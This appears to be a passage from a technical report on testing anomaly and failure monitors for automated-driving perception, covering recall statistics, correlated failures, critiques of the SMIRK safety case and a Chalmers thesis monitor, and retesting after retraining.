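A test that allows no misses needs the fewest failures, but it rejects many good monitors. A monitor with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 failures only 23% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test, because raising it afterwards until the monitor passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

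Trying many monitors on the same failures also weakens the result. A monitor whose true recall is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-failure test. If a developer tries 20 such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 62%.

Collecting the failures takes a lot of driving. In the invented example in the section on measuring monitors, a hazardous failure occurred about every 28 hours. At that rate, collecting 29 failures takes about 800 hours, and collecting 299 takes about 8,400. A better detector fails less often, so its monitor takes longer to test. Testing the false-alarm rate takes much less driving. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 30 hours of driving with good perception, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in ten hours.

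These figures assume that the failures in the test are a random sample of those the car will meet in use. A test set of daytime failures, for example, doesn't show how many nighttime failures the monitor would catch.

### Anomalies that nobody has recorded

A developer can't draw a random sample of objects that nobody has recorded, so no number of test images supports a claim of 99% recall on unknown anomalies. Substitute tests can support narrower claims.

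| Test | What it can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one class out of training | Whether the monitor flags a real class that it has never seen | Whether a truly new object would differ as much |
| Paste or generate objects | How detection depends on size and position | Whether the monitor reacts to the object or to signs of editing |
| Damage the images | Whether alarms begin before perception fails | Whether real dirt and fog have the same effect |
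| Simulate the drive | Whether the car reacts in time, even in dangerous scenes | Whether the result holds for real images |

In a leave-one-class-out test, each class counts as one case, however many pictures it contains. If a developer leaves out ten classes in turn and the monitor reliably flags every one, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor would reliably flag at least 74% of new classes. Even that figure assumes that new classes resemble a random draw from the same pool as the ten.

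Corrupting existing images produces many test images but few independent scenes. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to 2,212 images, which gave 33,180 corrupted images of the same 79 runways. The corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, which are the only inputs to their ODD monitor, so the test could not evaluate that monitor.

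Simulation limits the variety of normal scenes as well as anomalies, because nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes this as a particular problem for collecting examples of non-pedestrians. It also cites earlier work in which two simulators produced considerably different results for very similar test scenarios.

Tests that use known objects as substitutes for unknown ones are better at revealing a monitor's flaws than at proving that it works. If a developer removes cyclists from the training data and the monitor still accepts them as normal, it will probably also accept some unknown objects.

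### When the detector and the monitor fail together

A detector that fails once in 1,000 cases and a monitor that independently misses 1% of failures leave one unflagged failure in 100,000 cases:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The monitor's 1% miss rate has to hold specifically for the cases in which the detector fails. If the detector fails in 100 of 100,000 cases and the monitor misses 30% of those failures, 30 go unflagged instead of one.

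Some scenes are hard for both networks, so their failures overlap even if the networks share no parts. In this invented example, one scene in ten is hard. A developer who spread artificial failures evenly over all scenes would measure the monitor's average.

| | Easy scenes (90%) | Hard scenes (10%) | Average over scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| Monitor misses a failure | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1% |

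Within each kind of scene, the detector's and the monitor's errors are independent. Together they still leave about 8 unflagged failures in 100,000 cases instead of 1, because the detector fails mostly in hard scenes, where the monitor is also weakest.

A monitor is more likely to miss the detector's errors when the two share features or training data. If the detector's features hardly distinguish a dark coat from a dark wall, a monitor that reads those features has little basis for raising an alarm. Shared labels can have the same effect. If annotators overlooked people in deep shade, the detector learns to ignore such people, and a monitor trained on the same labels learns that an empty output is correct there.

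The developer measures the overlap by counting this detector's real failures that the monitor doesn't flag. A large overlap shows up quickly, because a monitor that misses 30% of failures has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the first ten. Ruling out a small overlap takes far more data. If the detector fails once in 1,000 cases, a random sample needs about 299,000 cases to include 299 failures. Testing the detector and monitor together takes about as many cases to support a claimed rate of 1 unflagged failure in 100,000 cases, so measuring the two rates separately and multiplying them doesn't reduce the testing needed.

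The developer can also investigate the cause of an overlap by building a second monitor with its own features and training data. If the second monitor catches many of the failures that the first one misses, at the same false alarm rate, the shared parts are probably responsible.

### SMIRK's safety case

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers published a complete safety case for its learned components, following AMLAS, a University of York method for building such cases. Readers can use it to trace a learned monitor from requirement to test result, which is rarely possible.

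SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A neural network then uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image inside the pedestrian's bounding box. The car brakes only if the reconstruction error is below a threshold and the object passes plausibility rules.

SMIRK's autoencoder runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it can only cancel braking and can't catch a pedestrian the network missed. It guards against ghost braking, such as an emergency stop for a traffic cone. The SMIRK team considered ghost braking hard to control because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract sudden braking by the car.

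The safety claim covers a narrow operational design domain. The simulated car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five basic shapes. The team used three figures and a cylinder for development. It withheld a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, which engineers from another company led. The table shows the results on the withheld figures and shapes.

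| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder. The safety case concludes that the complete system meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, while the results compare the 2.3% figure with a limit of 3%.

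The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid and removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres. It also turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres. Because 97% of the verification images showed pedestrians, these counts don't show the trade-off on a road with many more cones than people.

Of the new misses, 92% involved the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. If the three figures in that data appeared equally often at close range, the system missed him in about 8% of images within 50 metres, which exceeds the 7% limit. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The construction worker arguably did look unlike the three figures in the training data, but the autoencoder's alarm would have cancelled braking for a real person.

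Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, so one false alarm can cancel braking for the rest of the approach. The team also switched the check off within 10 metres because the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at that range.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Four of the 25 encounters involved the construction worker. If the autoencoder wrongly cancelled braking for him in 30% of encounters, SMIRK would still brake in all four 24% of the time.

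SMIRK also never braked for a basic shape in 13 scenarios and their 13 slightly altered repeats. Even if all 26 tests were independent, this result would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters. The safety case is a good model for organising evidence, but its tests are too few and too similar to support a claim of high failure recall, even in the simulator.

### The Chalmers monitor

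*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology supervised at Volvo Cars, describes a monitor that uses the detector's own features. Chen and Wang trained the YOLOv5 detector on images from the CARLA simulator and measured how far a new image's features lay from the centre of the training features. This design avoids calculating a second set of features, but it creates the risk of shared failures described above.

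When Chen and Wang added noise to the images, the distance rose and the overlap between detected and true objects fell, so the distance works as a measure of this kind of damage. Distances were mostly between 180 and 200 for images from the training town, but ranged from 220 to 260 for images from other simulated towns and from 260 to 280 for unrelated photographs.

The threshold of 240, chosen from this distribution, would reject many ordinary streets in other towns. The thesis also reports that the detector's training images came from seven simulated maps, so some of those streets may not have been new to the detector.

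To validate the monitor, Chen and Wang took noisy images with distances between 235 and 245 and removed the ones it flagged. This raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354, a 24.6% increase that they describe as strong evidence that the method works. But an IoU of 0.035 suggests that the detector found almost nothing in the images the monitor accepted, so the monitor probably missed many perception failures. The thesis doesn't report failure recall or a false alarm rate, and it doesn't use separate data to set the threshold.

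### What a guarantee can cover

Formal verification can prove that a monitor follows its rule on every input, rather than only on the inputs tested. According to Dario and colleagues, monitors that check the operational design domain with fixed rules can be verified and certified. For example, an engineer could prove that the software raises an alarm whenever the aircraft's measured roll exceeds 10 degrees. The same approach could work for their model-scope monitor, which compares the network's features with stored ranges. An engineer could prove that it rejects every value outside those ranges, but only test data can show how many failures this catches. In their test, the monitor caught only about one in five.

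Statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Conformal thresholds require exchangeability, for example, and the results of Garov and Chaudhuri require a minimum distance between normal and unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can verify these assumptions for an object that has never appeared in a recording, so the guarantees don't cover the unknown objects for which developers most want them.

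### Faults in the monitor and checks in the field

A monitor can also stop working because of an ordinary hardware or software fault. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working monitor when perception is good. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal, and the car should treat a missing signal as a fault.

A known-answer test can reveal subtler faults. At start-up and at intervals during the drive, the software gives the monitor one stored image that must cause an alarm and one that must not, then compares the scores with those recorded at release. The car with the electric steering runs a similar test on its relay each time it starts. Passing the known-answer test shows that the monitor still calculates as it did at release, but not that it catches new perception failures. Memory checks and lockstep processors can detect hardware faults in the monitor,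 as they do for other software.

Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately corrupt values to see how software reacts, is less informative for a neural network. Henriksson explains that a network can have millions of parameters, so nobody can test enough combinations of corrupted weights to establish robustness. He suggests Monte Carlo dropout as a possible replacement because it shows how the network behaves with parts switched off. He also reports that about two-thirds of ISO 26262's software techniques for the highest integrity level either don't apply to machine learning or need adaptation. This is true for a learned monitor as well as for the detector.

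Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep logging violations of its requirements after release, since these could invalidate the safety case. Engineers can review a sample of alarms to count the false ones, but missed failures produce no alarms to review. If one frame in 100,000 shows a hazardous failure, a reviewer checking random frames would need to look at about 100,000 to find one.

It is more efficient to save recordings of hard braking, driver interventions, late first detections and disagreements between sensors. These recordings reveal new kinds of failure, but they aren't a random sample, so the monitor's recall on them may differ from its recall on the road. Tracking the alarm rate is also useful. A sudden rise may come from a new season or a misaligned camera, and a sudden fall may mean the monitor is broken.

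### Testing again after retraining

When a developer retrains the detector, the monitor's old test results no longer apply. Henriksson and colleagues found that a monitor can get much worse even if the network's accuracy hardly changes. The developer therefore has to set the threshold again and repeat the tests, even if the monitor's code is unchanged. A new camera, lower numerical precision on the chip or a change to image processing can require the same.

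The old collection of failures is not enough for the new test. If the new detector handles 200 of the 299 old failures correctly, only 99 remain to test the monitor on. Catching all 99 would support a recall of 97%, but only for failures that both versions share. The collection contains none of the mistakes that only the new detector makes, and the monitor may be worst at catching those.

The developer should therefore keep complete recordings of ordinary drives as well as the failures found in them. The developer can then run the new detector on all 8,400 hours from the earlier example and collect its failures without driving the route again. This works only if neither the detector nor the monitor was trained on those recordings. With each release, the developer also learns more about what the recordings contain and may tune the system to them, so new drives need to be added regularly.
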